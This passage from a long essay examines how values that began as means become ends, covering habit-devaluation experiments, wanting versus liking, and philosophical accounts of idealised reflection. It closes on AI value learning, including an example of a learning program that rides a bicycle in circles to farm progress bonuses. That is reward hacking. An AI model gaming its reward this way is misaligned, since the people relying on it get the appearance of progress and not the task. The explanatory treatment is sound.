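Tasting the sugar water showed the animals how unpleasant it had become, but taught them nothing new about where the first action led. Apparently they already knew that it led to the sugar water, but were still relying on the value they had given the sugar water before. Balleine and Dickinson call this updating of value "incentive learning", and think that actions far from the reward depend on it, while actions close to the reward respond more directly to the change in the reward.

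People can learn a lot from being told things, so they may not need to try everything again to update how much they value it. But someone who has saved for twenty years to retire to a fishing village may have an excellent plan based on an old estimate of how much he likes fishing. He could not find out whether he still likes it that much by checking each step of the plan, and would need to spend a week in the village.

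### Do people form such habits?

A 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues was for years the best evidence that training makes people insensitive to a reward's value. Thirty-one people learned to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain patterns on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

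De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to produce habits through longer training, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed each time. In one of the other experiments, students pressed a foot pedal to prevent an electric shock to the wrist. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Those with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal in response to that wrist's warning signal.

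Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, repeated Tricomi's experiment and also found that longer training had no effect. But most people in both groups hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill, and the teams suggested that a single day of training had been enough to form a habit.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat it on the spot and could have been earning it for later. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After training, they told participants that one of the two would now reduce their earnings.

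Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted to the change, and most of the other 36 adjusted somewhat. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the change. Of those who trained for one day, 56% clearly adjusted, compared with 77% of those who trained for three. People who adjusted less tended to find the outcome that now cost them money more pleasant, which suggests that some had not understood the announcement. This correlation was modest (0.32), so misunderstanding probably does not explain every case. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in Pool's and Gera's data.

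This is a useful warning about the removal test, which shows little unless the purpose has really gone.

### Old responses under time pressure

People may also have habits that they are good at suppressing. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* by making people respond almost at once. Participants played a character called Sam, who enjoyed meeting people and being in nature. Four coloured buildings represented organisations that offered Sam one or the other, and participants learned whether to contact each by phone or by bicycle. They completed 1,440 training trials over six days.

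One group of 29 people then heard that Sam was bored with one of the two pleasures, so they should stop contacting the organisations that provided it. Even with only 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they did not respond on about 83% of the relevant trials. Some of these were failures to respond in time, since they also did not respond on about 21% of the trials where they should have. But there was no sign of a strong habit that only slow thought could restrain.

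Another group of 28 heard instead that two organisations had swapped their preferred method of contact. With the same short preparation time, they were right on 89% of trials with the unchanged organisations but only 64% with the changed ones. With more time, they made far fewer of these errors. Training had evidently left a fast link between each building and the old response. The link interfered when people had to choose between phone and bicycle, but it did not make them keep pursuing a pleasure Sam no longer wanted.

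The training also seems to have made people worse at saying what their actions were for. The first group correctly matched buildings to pleasures 93% of the time before training, but only 79% after six days of it, even though every correct response had shown them the relevant pleasure. They only needed to know which response went with which building, so they could do well while forgetting which pleasure it led to. This is direct but small-scale evidence for Yudkowsky's suspicion that people don't store the history of their values. Those who remembered less also tended to distinguish less between the two pleasures in the test, although the relationship was weak.

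Other recent studies have also found that training alone seldom makes people insensitive to value. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and also failed to detect habit induction. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* reports that with repetition, people's responses felt more automatic but were no more habitual by the devaluation test. So someone who says they do something without thinking may still stop once it becomes pointless.

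All this training lasted days, and many human habits are decades old. Rafei and colleagues mention an experiment in which people struggled to withhold responses based on associations they had learned long before, such as A with 1 and B with 2. The laboratory results count against the idea that a few thousand repetitions detach an action from its purpose, but we can infer much less from them about a man who has saved money every week for forty years.

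### Telling an old estimate from an end

Cached values and ends look alike just after a purpose disappears, but they should separate with time. Suppose one person works in a garden only for the vegetables, which have a reward of 10, while another also enjoys the work itself, which has a reward of 3. Gardening starts with a value of 10 for the first person and 13 for the second. If both gardens stop producing anything, and each season closes half the gap between the stored value and what gardening now gives, their values change like this:

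| Seasons without vegetables | Vegetables only | Vegetables and enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 13 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| Many | 0 | 3 |

After one season both still want to garden, and an observer could easily think both love it, but after many seasons only one still wants to. By this standard, the mother in Allport's example is a better case of an end than most laboratory cases, because she stood by her son through years in which he brought her only losses. But a habit that doesn't depend on value could last just as long, so duration rules out only the explanation that the stored value is out of date.

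The table also applies only if people keep encountering the results of their actions, and some behaviour prevents that. If nobody had told de Wit's students about the electrodes, those who always pressed the pedal in time would never have discovered that the shocks had stopped. A miser who never spends can keep an old estimate of what money is worth to him. He would not correct it by imagining life without the purpose either, if he used the same estimate to imagine it.

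### Wanting without liking

So far "reward" has meant whatever a state gives now. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that reward is at least two things, which they call "wanting" and "liking". Their best-known evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. The rats would starve beside a pile of food unless somebody fed them. When the experimenters put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as healthy rats do. They seemed to enjoy the sugar as much as ever but had no urge to get it.

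*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) summarises later research by Berridge and others on where pleasure comes from. Small "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add a "pleasure gloss" to a sensation that is not pleasant in itself, while desire depends on the dopamine system. Berridge and Robinson used this distinction between pleasure and desire to explain addiction, in which people can crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

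Cues can also attract an animal in their own right. When a signal announces sugar, some rats go to the place where the sugar will arrive and others go to the signal. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that after the experimenters made the sugar nauseating, the rats lost interest in the place where it arrived but were still attracted to the signal.

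This complicates the phrase "wanted for its own sake". An addict may crave a drug that no longer gives him pleasure, serves no further purpose and has made him lose his job. His craving passes the removal test and so counts as a terminal value, though he may wish he could be rid of it. The rats without dopamine, by contrast, still enjoyed sugar but would not have walked across the cage for it. If an end is whatever attracts us without a further purpose, the addict has one and the rats do not, but the reverse is true if an end is whatever we enjoy for itself.

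Muehlhauser and Helm give a reason to doubt that pleasure was the real end all along and that craving is only an unreliable way of pursuing it. They imagine a powerful machine that maximises human pleasure by making the experience of lying motionless on the ground as pleasurable as possible. Most people don't want that life, so they apparently want some things besides pleasure. Their reluctance could itself rest on a cached value, since nobody has tried such a life. That explanation works less well for the mother in Allport's example, who has had years to learn that her son brings her little pleasure.

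The definition therefore has to specify what "wants" means. For questions about reflection, it makes sense to count cravings as terminal when nothing further explains them, and then ask separately whether the person would keep them.

### Does "intrinsic motivation" explain anything?

Psychologists often explain behaviour by naming a motive. They may say, for example, that people explore, practise and look for feedback because they have a need for competence or are intrinsically motivated. In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) object that such a motive is a black box. It groups several kinds of behaviour together and helps to predict them, but it does not explain what produces them.

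They describe an alternative to assuming a need for competence. In it, an agent notices gaps in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill each one, and looks for the information if the estimate is high enough. Finding the information is rewarding, so the agent comes to value more of the same kind. What it learns also reveals new gaps, so it keeps searching. To an observer, this agent would seem to have a drive to master its surroundings, but no part of it represents mastery, and the drive is the observer's summary of what the parts do together.

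Terminal values could be summaries of the same sort. A pianist who says she plays "for the sake of playing well" may be describing a pattern in her own behaviour, produced by many small rewards for getting a passage right or hearing something new. If so, nothing in her brain would match the value she describes.

Murayama and Jach concede much of what a defender of ends would reply. Their agent still looks for information because information is rewarding, and they accept that any such model has to assume something that starts behaviour. So the model replaces a broad end, competence, with a narrower one, information. They also hold that explanations at different levels can both be right. Whether the pianist would keep playing if it brought her no money or praise is a question about her behaviour, and it has an answer even if no single part of her brain represents "playing well".

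Their argument is a bigger problem for the measures. Two people with the same score for intrinsic motivation may be motivated for different reasons, and reflection could affect those reasons differently. If the pianist's enjoyment depends on novelty, she may lose interest once she knows the repertoire, even if she sincerely says she plays for its own sake.

### Sweetness and calories

The rewards themselves also have an evolutionary history. Sweet foods gave our ancestors energy, and those who liked them tended to leave more descendants. We naturally say that a taste for sweetness is "for" getting calories, which makes sweetness sound like a means.

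But people can eat sweet food without seeking calories, because evolution made the taste itself rewarding. Diet drinks are an example of the removal test, since they keep the sweetness without nearly all the calories. Many people are happy with them, and some choose them because the calories are missing. These drinkers value sweetness as an end. A cyclist who swallows an energy gel halfway up a mountain wants the calories and might gladly do without the taste, so the sweetness is not even a means to what the cyclist wants.

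The separation isn't perfect, because animals also learn to prefer flavours that have regularly come with energy. Calories can therefore strengthen a liking during an animal's own life. Even then, the animal likes the flavour, and the calories are only a cause of that liking. Similarly, the 5 yuan may have helped the Chinese students to enjoy Marcus Aurelius without being what they enjoyed about him.

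Unlike a cached value, a liking for sweetness isn't an estimate of anything for the person who has it, so learning that it evolved because of calories doesn't correct a mistake. The evolutionary explanation is the same whether they decide to resist the liking to protect their teeth or keep it as one of the pleasures of life.

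## Philosophical argument: what reflection does to a means that has become an end

People who know where their love of money came from can still resist it or keep it, as they can a taste for sugar. Suppose a saver who, like Allport's miser, learned thrift when he was poor and now loves having money, chooses as if he were maximising

u = c + km

where c is what he spends on things he enjoys, m is money he holds and will never spend, and k is how much he cares about each unit of held money for its own sake. If k is 0.1, he prefers spending 8 and holding 30, which is worth 8 + 3 = 11, to spending 10 and holding nothing, which is worth 10. If k is 0, spending 8 and holding 30 is worth only 8, and he prefers to spend the 10. His choice flips when k is about 0.067.

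The saver is consistent whatever k is, because he ranks every combination of spending and holding by a single number. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) describes a traveller whose preferences form a circle. She prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays each time she exchanges tickets. Once she notices this, she has a reason to change at least one preference. The saver's preferences can't form a circle, so he can't use consistency to decide whether money should count.

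### What each step of reflection can change

The other parts of reflection, such as correcting beliefs and counting costs, affect the saver in different ways.

Suppose he thinks his k is 0.1, but half of that comes from a belief that his neighbours admire him for being rich. He then learns that they don't know he has any money. Half of what he took for love of money was a wish for admiration, so his real k is 0.05. Holding 30 and spending 8 is now worth 9.5, so he would rather spend the 10. If only a fifth had come from the false belief, k would be 0.08, the total would be 10.4, and he would keep holding the money.

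Learning the cost can change what he does without changing what he wants. If holding 30 turns out to cost him 4 units of spending instead of 2, the total is 6 + 3 = 9, and he should spend. But k is still 0.1, so he will go back to holding money if the cost falls.

Comparing values is harder because the saver may also have desires about his own desires. Carlsmith gives the example of Harriet, who wants her co-worker to fail and suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most people would say reflection should remove the sadistic desire. Carlsmith asks why her desire to be rid of it should take priority, when both are only desires. The saver may wish he cared less about money, and also feel that this wish is just guilt.

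Carlsmith uses eight cases to make idealised reflection attractive, but he thinks only one is a straightforward mistake about means. In that case, Alfred wants to make his puppy happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings. In most of the others, a person who reflects has to drop something they want or rank it below something else, and the facts alone don't determine how. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make that choice.

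### Keeping the desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a psychological test of whether a desire is rational. A person repeatedly pictures the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. The desire is irrational if it would not survive this process, and rational otherwise. Brandt called the process "cognitive psychotherapy", but it doesn't require a therapist. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt excluded rewards, evaluative language, other people's prestige and relaxation exercises, so that only facts and logic could influence the desire.

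Brandt applied the test to desires for things wanted for their own sake. He defined these, much as in the removal test, as desires that would persist if the person stopped thinking about all consequences. The saver would therefore picture the holidays he is not taking, the cold house he will grow old in and the cousins who will inherit everything. His love of money was irrational if k sinks to zero, and rational if k stays at 0.1.

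This test is attractive because nobody has to say in advance what is worth wanting. But the result depends on how hard a desire is to change. Brandt accepted that people learn some likings so firmly in childhood that nothing removes them, and he counted these as rational. So a saver who went hungry as a boy might pass while one who took up thrift last year fails, even if both now feel the same about money and give up the same pleasures for it. Sennett adds the examples of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers and an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job. One could reply that such people have never fully taken in the facts, but Sennett objects that this is either speculation or assumes what it is meant to prove.

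*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter by Adrian Piper, argues that Brandt's definition of "relevant" information is circular. For Brandt, information is relevant to a desire only if it affects the desire. If a drinker reads what alcohol does to the liver and still wants to drink himself into oblivion, the medical facts were irrelevant, so nobody can criticise him for ignoring them. Piper contrasts this with one reading of Mill, on which experienced judges choose the higher pleasures because they recognise them as higher. Brandt's theory leaves nothing of this kind to recognise, because a desire becomes rational just by surviving exposure to the relevant information.

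Desires can also disappear for bad reasons. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines someone who wants to spend his life with his partner but would fall out of love if he knew every thought the partner has ever had. Someone else wants tripe for dinner but would lose his appetite if he repeatedly pictured where it came from. Hubin sees no reason for either to change his plans, since they may just be insecure or squeamish. Vivid facts might even upset a person's brain chemistry so badly that he stopped wanting anything, which would prove nothing about his earlier desires. Hubin concludes that Brandt's test shows only whether a desire would survive the facts, when what matters is whether it should.

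This objection is convincing against using Brandt to decide which values deserve to survive. It has less force if the aim is only to predict what reflection would do, because Brandt's account is about what would happen. But the prediction would still depend on how squeamish the person was and how often he pictured each fact, and somebody has to decide how much picturing counts as reflection.

Hubin's own view is close to Hume's. He argues that a basic desire, one that no other desire motivates, gives a person some reason to act on it whatever its object, as long as the object is logically possible. Others can criticise the desire for its effects, such as interfering with things the person wants more. On this view, a saver with a k of 0.1 has a reason to hold money and a saver with a k of 0 does not, and neither is making a mistake.

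### Fitting principles to judgments

In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a person revises their convictions in light of one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person starts with considered judgments, which they make confidently when they are calm and reasonably well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that account for these judgments. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever seems less compelling, and continue until their principles and judgments agree.

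In a narrow equilibrium, the person removes inconsistencies from the judgments they began with. In a wide one, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls preferred the wide version, though he doubted anyone could complete it.

The saver might judge that it is foolish to die with a chest full of coins, and notice that this judgment fits the principle that tools matter only for what people do with them. If he accepts the principle, his k should be 0. But he may also admire thrift, and be surer of that than of any principle about tools. He could then reject the principle, perhaps because he can imagine treasuring an old violin even if nobody played it. Both resolutions follow the method correctly.

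Rawls designed reflective equilibrium for questions of justice, and it needs some adjustment to fit this question. It works on judgments, and a saver who likes having money may not judge that money is worth having for its own sake. If he regards his liking as a taste, like a taste for chocolate, there may be no judgment for a principle to contradict.

Brandt objected that the method could produce a coherent fiction, since people's confidence in a belief is no evidence that it is true. Defenders reply that the justification comes from comparing the belief with every serious alternative. For someone who thinks there is no truth about ends beyond a person's own attitudes, the danger is instead that the result may depend on where the person starts and how they happen to proceed.

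Rawls allowed that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that both the initial judgments and "the course of reflection itself" might affect the result. The encyclopedia describes an experiment in which professional philosophers gave different judgments depending on how cases were ordered and worded. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. A philosopher who knows about this effect can try to allow for it, but learning that the order mattered does not show which order was right.

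Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated the process on a computer. Each simulated person starts with a rule and considers cases one at a time, where a case is a list of yes-or-no features. If the rule conflicts with an intuition about a case, the person can ignore the intuition, put the case aside, change the rule or apply the rule less strictly. By design, everyone eventually reaches an equilibrium, but the simulated people tended to reach different ones. Giving them the same starting rules, the same intuitions or similar ways of handling conflicts helped them converge, but they could still diverge with a great deal in common.

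Baumgaertner and Lassiter made the model favourable to the method, because they expected that real complications should make agreement harder. But the simulated people never hear an argument or learn any psychology, so their reflection is closer to the narrow kind. They also never talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think that talking helps explain why real communities agree as much as they do. Several of these simulated people can be thought of as versions of the saver, because he too could have resolved his first conflict either by keeping the principle about tools or by keeping his admiration for thrift.

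### Whether fully rational people would agree

Michael Smith gave the most optimistic answer in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that what a person has reason to do depends on what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly, which includes making their desires more coherent and unified. For example, a woman who wants to help her neighbour, a colleague and a stranger on a train may come to want people in general to do well, because this broader desire makes sense of the other three. She then has a reason to help people she had never thought about.

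Smith also held that when we talk about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. If they wouldn't, he thought, there would be no reasons of the kind we talk about. He was hopeful that they would converge, because argument has settled some deep moral disagreements, such as whether slavery is acceptable.

If Smith was right, there is a correct k, and everyone who reflected well enough would find it. But it's unclear how making desires more unified would lead the saver to it. Suppose he hoards money, firewood and tinned food. He could unify these desires by coming to want safety, which would make money a means, or by coming to want a full store for its own sake, which would make money an example of his end. Either way, he adds one general desire that covers all three particular ones. Setting k to 0 gives a simpler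 formula than either, but Carlsmith asks why simplicity should count here. Scientists may favour simple theories because the truth is often simple, but that reason doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about what to want.

Philosophers have imagined people who seem fully coherent and still want terrible or pointless things. Allan Gibbard described a coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to keep her alive, and whose other preferences all fit with this one. Real people with anorexia are often torn about it, so the example concerns only what coherence allows. Gibbard also described an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows all the facts, including exactly how his victims feel, and makes no errors in reasoning.

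Sharon Street accepts that such a Caligula would have reason to torture people. She holds a form of constructivism on which a person's reasons are whatever follows from their values and the facts. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, describes the theory as an attempt to avoid substantive assumptions about what is good while still allowing people to be mistaken about their reasons. For example, Harriet can be wrong about what she has most reason to do if her other values count against her sadistic desire. But a man whose values all favour cruelty has none that count against it.

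Many people think this is enough to reject the theory. A reader of the philosophy blog exapologist (2013) says that part of Street's reply is to separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. We can say that Caligula's actions are morally monstrous without claiming that he has overlooked a reason that applies to him. Everyone else still has excellent reasons to lock him up.

The saver is a much milder case than Caligula, which strengthens the argument against convergence. If Caligula's coherence leaves us unsure whether he is making a mistake, we should be even less sure that a harmless fondness for unspent money is one. Smith could correctly reply that nobody has shown such people to be fully rational, only that we can describe them. But he needed to argue that fully rational people like this are impossible, and progress on slavery supports convergence only among people who already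 had a lot in common.

### A man who does not mind pain on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit tried to show that some preferences are irrational even when they involve no false belief. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagined a man who cares about his future much as other people do, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no theory about Tuesdays being special. Parfit thought that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational, and most readers agree at first.

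Street argued in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. If he starts to care about the pain at midnight, when Tuesday arrives, he will book the painful operation on Monday and try to escape from it on Tuesday. His Tuesday self is almost a different person, so the trouble looks more like a conflict between two people than a mistake by one.

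Street therefore also considered a man she called Indy, whose attitude is the same every day of the week. Because of an odd feature of his biology, on Tuesdays he feels pain without being distressed by it, like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals. So it seems sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Indy's pain is itself different on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. He may therefore just prefer pain that doesn't make him suffer, as anyone would. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, the post has him choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, either of which a machine would produce. On Tuesday, the machine would first convince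 him that it was Wednesday, so that his detachment wouldn't help. Choosing Wednesday would show that he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would make him no longer seem sensible.

This is a good reply to Street's defence, because it shows that her example had removed the feature that made Parfit's man strange. But once that feature is restored, the only evidence against him is the strong impression that he is irrational, and Hubin gives a reason to distrust that impression. Parfit calls the man's concern arbitrary, and Hubin asks by what standard. The man can't give a reason for treating Tuesdays differently, but nobody can give a further reason for wanting to avoid pain at all. If he could point to something special about Tuesdays, his indifference would depend on that belief and would no longer be basic.

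Hubin says much the same about a woman who wants a saucer of mud, an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. We understand her if she explains that the mud is from her family's land and reminds her of home, but not if she just wants the mud. Hubin thinks our failure to understand her doesn't show that her desire gives her no reason to act. Almost everybody wants to avoid pain, and biology explains why, but that desire has no deeper justification than the desire for mud.

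It is hard to believe that this man has no reason to avoid agony on Tuesdays, and a philosopher who thinks that pain is bad whatever anyone's attitude to it can simply explain what he is missing. But that explanation assumes an objective standard of value, which goes beyond reflecting on what the man already cares about. It also doesn't obviously help with the saver, since an objective standard by which agony is bad might not apply to a modest k.

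### One judge for every life

Brandt's and Smith's theories both rely on the desires of an idealised version of the person, who knows everything relevant. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel questioned whether such an ideal self could exist. To compare the lives open to the person, her ideal self would need to know what each is like from the inside. She can't learn this about some lives by reading about them, and living them one after another doesn't work either, because each life changes how the next one feels. Someone who has lived in a modern city, for example, can't then find out what life in an Amish community is like for a person who has never known anything else.

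Sobel considered giving the judge amnesia between lives and restoring all the memories at the end, but he doubted that we should trust the result. The judge would suddenly remember thousands of incompatible lives, each with its own view of what matters, and would still have to choose a view from which to compare them.

Connie Rosati added a related difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). A person's character, as well as their information, affects what they can appreciate in a life. A timid man may know every fact about mountaineering and still not see its appeal, while a bold one may fail to appreciate a quiet routine. No one can have every temperament at once. And if the ideal self were so versatile that it had no particular character, an ordinary person might reasonably wonder why its preferences should matter to her.

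The saver faces this problem on a small scale. Some pleasures of frugality, such as delight in one good meal a month, may be available only to people who have never got used to luxury. A judge who is used to luxury may therefore underrate these pleasures, and one who has never known it may underrate luxury.

Carlsmith takes Rosati's worry further by imagining what full information would involve. A being that knew everything would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. Suppose a version of Carlsmith with such a brain shows him its ideal world, which is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in patterns he can't understand. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By the theory's definition, he would agree if he became that being. He still doesn't know whether it has seen something precious or lost touch with what he cares about.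 He also asks whether anyone deciding what to do for a dog would consult a galaxy-brained creature that used to be the dog.

### The same experiences in a different order

Carlsmith also worries that a person might reflect equally well by different routes and end with different values. In ordinary life, reading one book before another, or meeting a particular friend at twenty, changes what people care about. Even if everyone eventually had all the information, the order in which they learned it could still matter.

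An invented example shows how this could happen to the saver. Suppose a year of travelling halves his k, and a year of managing a fortune moves it halfway towards 0.14. His k starts at 0.1, and he does both.

| Order | k after the first year | k after the second year | Value of spending 8 and holding 30 | Choice against spending 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel, then fortune | 0.05 | 0.095 | 10.85 | Hold |
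| Fortune, then travel | 0.12 | 0.06 | 9.8 | Spend |

He has had the same experiences and learned the same facts either way. More of both wouldn't help, because if he kept alternating, his k would eventually swing between about 0.047 after travelling and 0.093 after managing the fortune, and his choice would depend on what he had done last. His k would settle if real experiences have effects that fade or that don't depend on their order, as they may. Whether they do is a psychological question, and neither consistency nor full information guarantees it.

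One could choose between ways of reflecting by asking the person which one they trust. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition partly does this, because it appeals to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. But people can have conflicting views about how to reflect, as well as about what to want. And if their present opinion determines which way of reflecting is right, they can't be mistaken about it. Yet a person who learned that his favourite method would make him abandon his children might sensibly reject the method.

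Asking which method the person would trust after reflecting is circular, because the answer depends on how they reflected. Many methods would also lead the person to approve of the method used. Carlsmith points out that someone who brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips could probably make him remember the brainwashing as a moment of insight.

Carlsmith still thinks some values can be ruled out. The many possible versions of a person may disagree about a great deal and still agree that eating as many bricks as possible would be a mistake. A reader of the essay suggested taking small steps, so that each slightly improved self approves the next, and Carlsmith thought this was reasonable. This method would probably detect brainwashing, but it would not help the saver choose between travelling first and managing the fortune first, because he might approve every step of either route.

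### Why someone might keep an end that began as a means

None of these arguments gives the saver a reason to keep his love of money. He has it only because money was once useful to him, but a value's origin does not refute it. Hubin imagines a woman who has turned on taps for a cool drink so often that she now wants to turn them on for its own sake. He counts this as a basic desire because whether a desire is basic depends on how it relates to her other desires and beliefs now, not on how it arose. The same is true of a taste for sweetness.

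The origin of a value can still be good evidence of why someone holds it now. Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in. If that wish still motivates her, Betty has learned that she is pursuing the cause as a means. She could check by imagining whether she would still care about the cause if Beatrice lost interest. The case would be different if Beatrice had moved away ten years ago and Betty had gone on campaigning alone.

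In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), Harry Frankfurt argued that ends are useful because without them a person would have nothing worth doing. People need purposeful activity, and only something they care about for its own sake can supply it. On this view, means get their value from ends, as we usually think, but ends are also valuable because they make this activity possible. When someone decides what to care about, it therefore matters what pursuing it would be like, since even a splendid goal would occupy very little of a person's life if anybody could reach it by pressing a button.

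A person can have a further reason to acquire an end without that end becoming a means. David Schmidtz explained how in *Choosing Ends* (1994), where he described "maieutic" ends, from the Greek word for midwifery, which people achieve by coming to have other ends. For example, a student who wants a career to devote herself to may settle on medicine. Once she is devoted to it, her search is over, and she treats patients because she cares about medicine. Her earlier wish explains why it was rational to acquire this end, but she doesn't practise medicine to satisfy that wish. If she did, she would not yet have the devotion she was looking for.

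Mill noticed something similar about happiness. As Hubin puts it, people who want their own happiness above everything else may have to cultivate other desires to get it. A reflective person can therefore have a good instrumental reason to keep a terminal value.

This defence is strongest for values that structure a whole life, such as a vocation or a friendship, which a person could not replace without losing most of what made them useful. It is weaker for the saver. Counting his money may give him something to look forward to every evening, but carpentry might do the same and also produce something useful. An attitude can also be useful even if its object isn't worthy of it. If a rich eccentric offered someone a fortune to love a saucer of mud, that person would have an excellent reason to acquire the love but still couldn't say what was good about the mud.

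In *Rethinking Intrinsic Value* (1998), Shelly Kagan argued that a thing can be valuable for its own sake partly because of what it can do. An enthusiast may value a racing car as an end, partly for how well it races. This example is close to Korsgaard's enamelled frying pan, but it gives usefulness a larger role because the car's usefulness is among the things its owner admires.

On Kagan's view, the saver may love money because it could buy almost anything, even though he never intends to spend it. If the government cancelled the currency, he would lose interest in his banknotes, so the removal test would be as misleading for him as for the owner of the pan. It may be more accurate to say that his real end is the power to buy things and that the notes are a means to it, but he would still be treating as an end something that most people want only for what it leads to.

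### Dropped, endorsed or undetermined

After reflecting, a person may drop the terminal part of a mixed value, endorse it, or reach different answers depending on how they reflect.

Betty is an example of the first. Her cause felt to her like an end in itself, and it also brought her friends. After she learns where her passion came from, she may still go to meetings to see Beatrice, but she no longer cares about the cause for its own sake. She has to give up something she sincerely felt, unlike the people who earned fewer jokes after a researcher asked how many they wanted.

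Attachment to a home town usually survives reflection. It is useful to live where one knows the doctor and the shopkeepers, and many people also love the place itself. Carlsmith remarks that they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and that the same goes for their families. Most people have always known that they could have been born elsewhere, and it doesn't make them love the place any less, even though a process that can attach people to anything might seem no better than brainwashing. Unlike Betty, they don't find that the attachment was secretly a means to something else. If they also ask what they give up by staying, some will move away for work and still miss the town, just as the saver could stop holding money while his k stayed the same.

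An example of the undetermined outcome is a man who helps other people partly because he cares about them and partly because it makes him popular. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If the man reads it, he will stop caring about others for their own sake and believe he has outgrown an illusion, but if he doesn't, he will go on caring and regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing. He can predict both results in advance, but that doesn't settle whether he should read the novel.

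The argument for reading the novel is that reflection should include as much information as possible. But the man could learn everything the novel says about egoism from a summary, so if only the novel itself would change him, the change would come from something other than information. An admirer of the book would answer that a summary leaves out what makes a way of life attractive, just as a description of a concert leaves out the music. Both arguments are reasonable, and choosing between them already requires a view about which influences a person should welcome.

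A person could also remain divided. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that ambivalence, by which they mean unresolved inconsistent desires, is sometimes appropriate. The novel reader's case is different, because he would be wholehearted at the end of either route. But their argument suggests that reflection could leave the saver seeing both the case for holding his money and the case for spending it, with no settled k.

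Carlsmith thinks that in such cases people have to choose, and that the choice partly creates the value. He thinks this holds even when every form of reflection agrees. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply refuse to follow it. This seems right about an imaginary self, which can advise a person but can't compel them. It is less convincing for Betty, who has a fact to discover about her own motives and would be deceiving herself if she just decided they were noble. The saver who could end at 0.06 or 0.095 has no such fact left to find. He may have to decide what kind of person he wants to be before he can say whether he loves money, and his years of saving have already shaped the mind he will use to decide.

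## Formal results on choices: why behaviour does not show which values are ends

The saver can ask himself whether he loves money. Anyone else who wanted to extrapolate his values would first need to know what he values now, and would have to learn most of that from what he does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this difficulty with Alice, whose AI assistant learns her preferences by watching her choose. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she would rather have ice cream, it should look for a healthier kind.

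The assistant could watch Alice make the same choice every day for years and still not know whether she values what she chooses as an end or as a means. This follows from a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999.

### Moving reward from an end to a means

A program that learns by trial and error can take a very long time to find a distant goal, so programmers often add rewards for progress. Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a program that was learning to ride a bicycle. Its programmers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. In Klassen's simplified version, every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1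 point, so a program that repeats them forever collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

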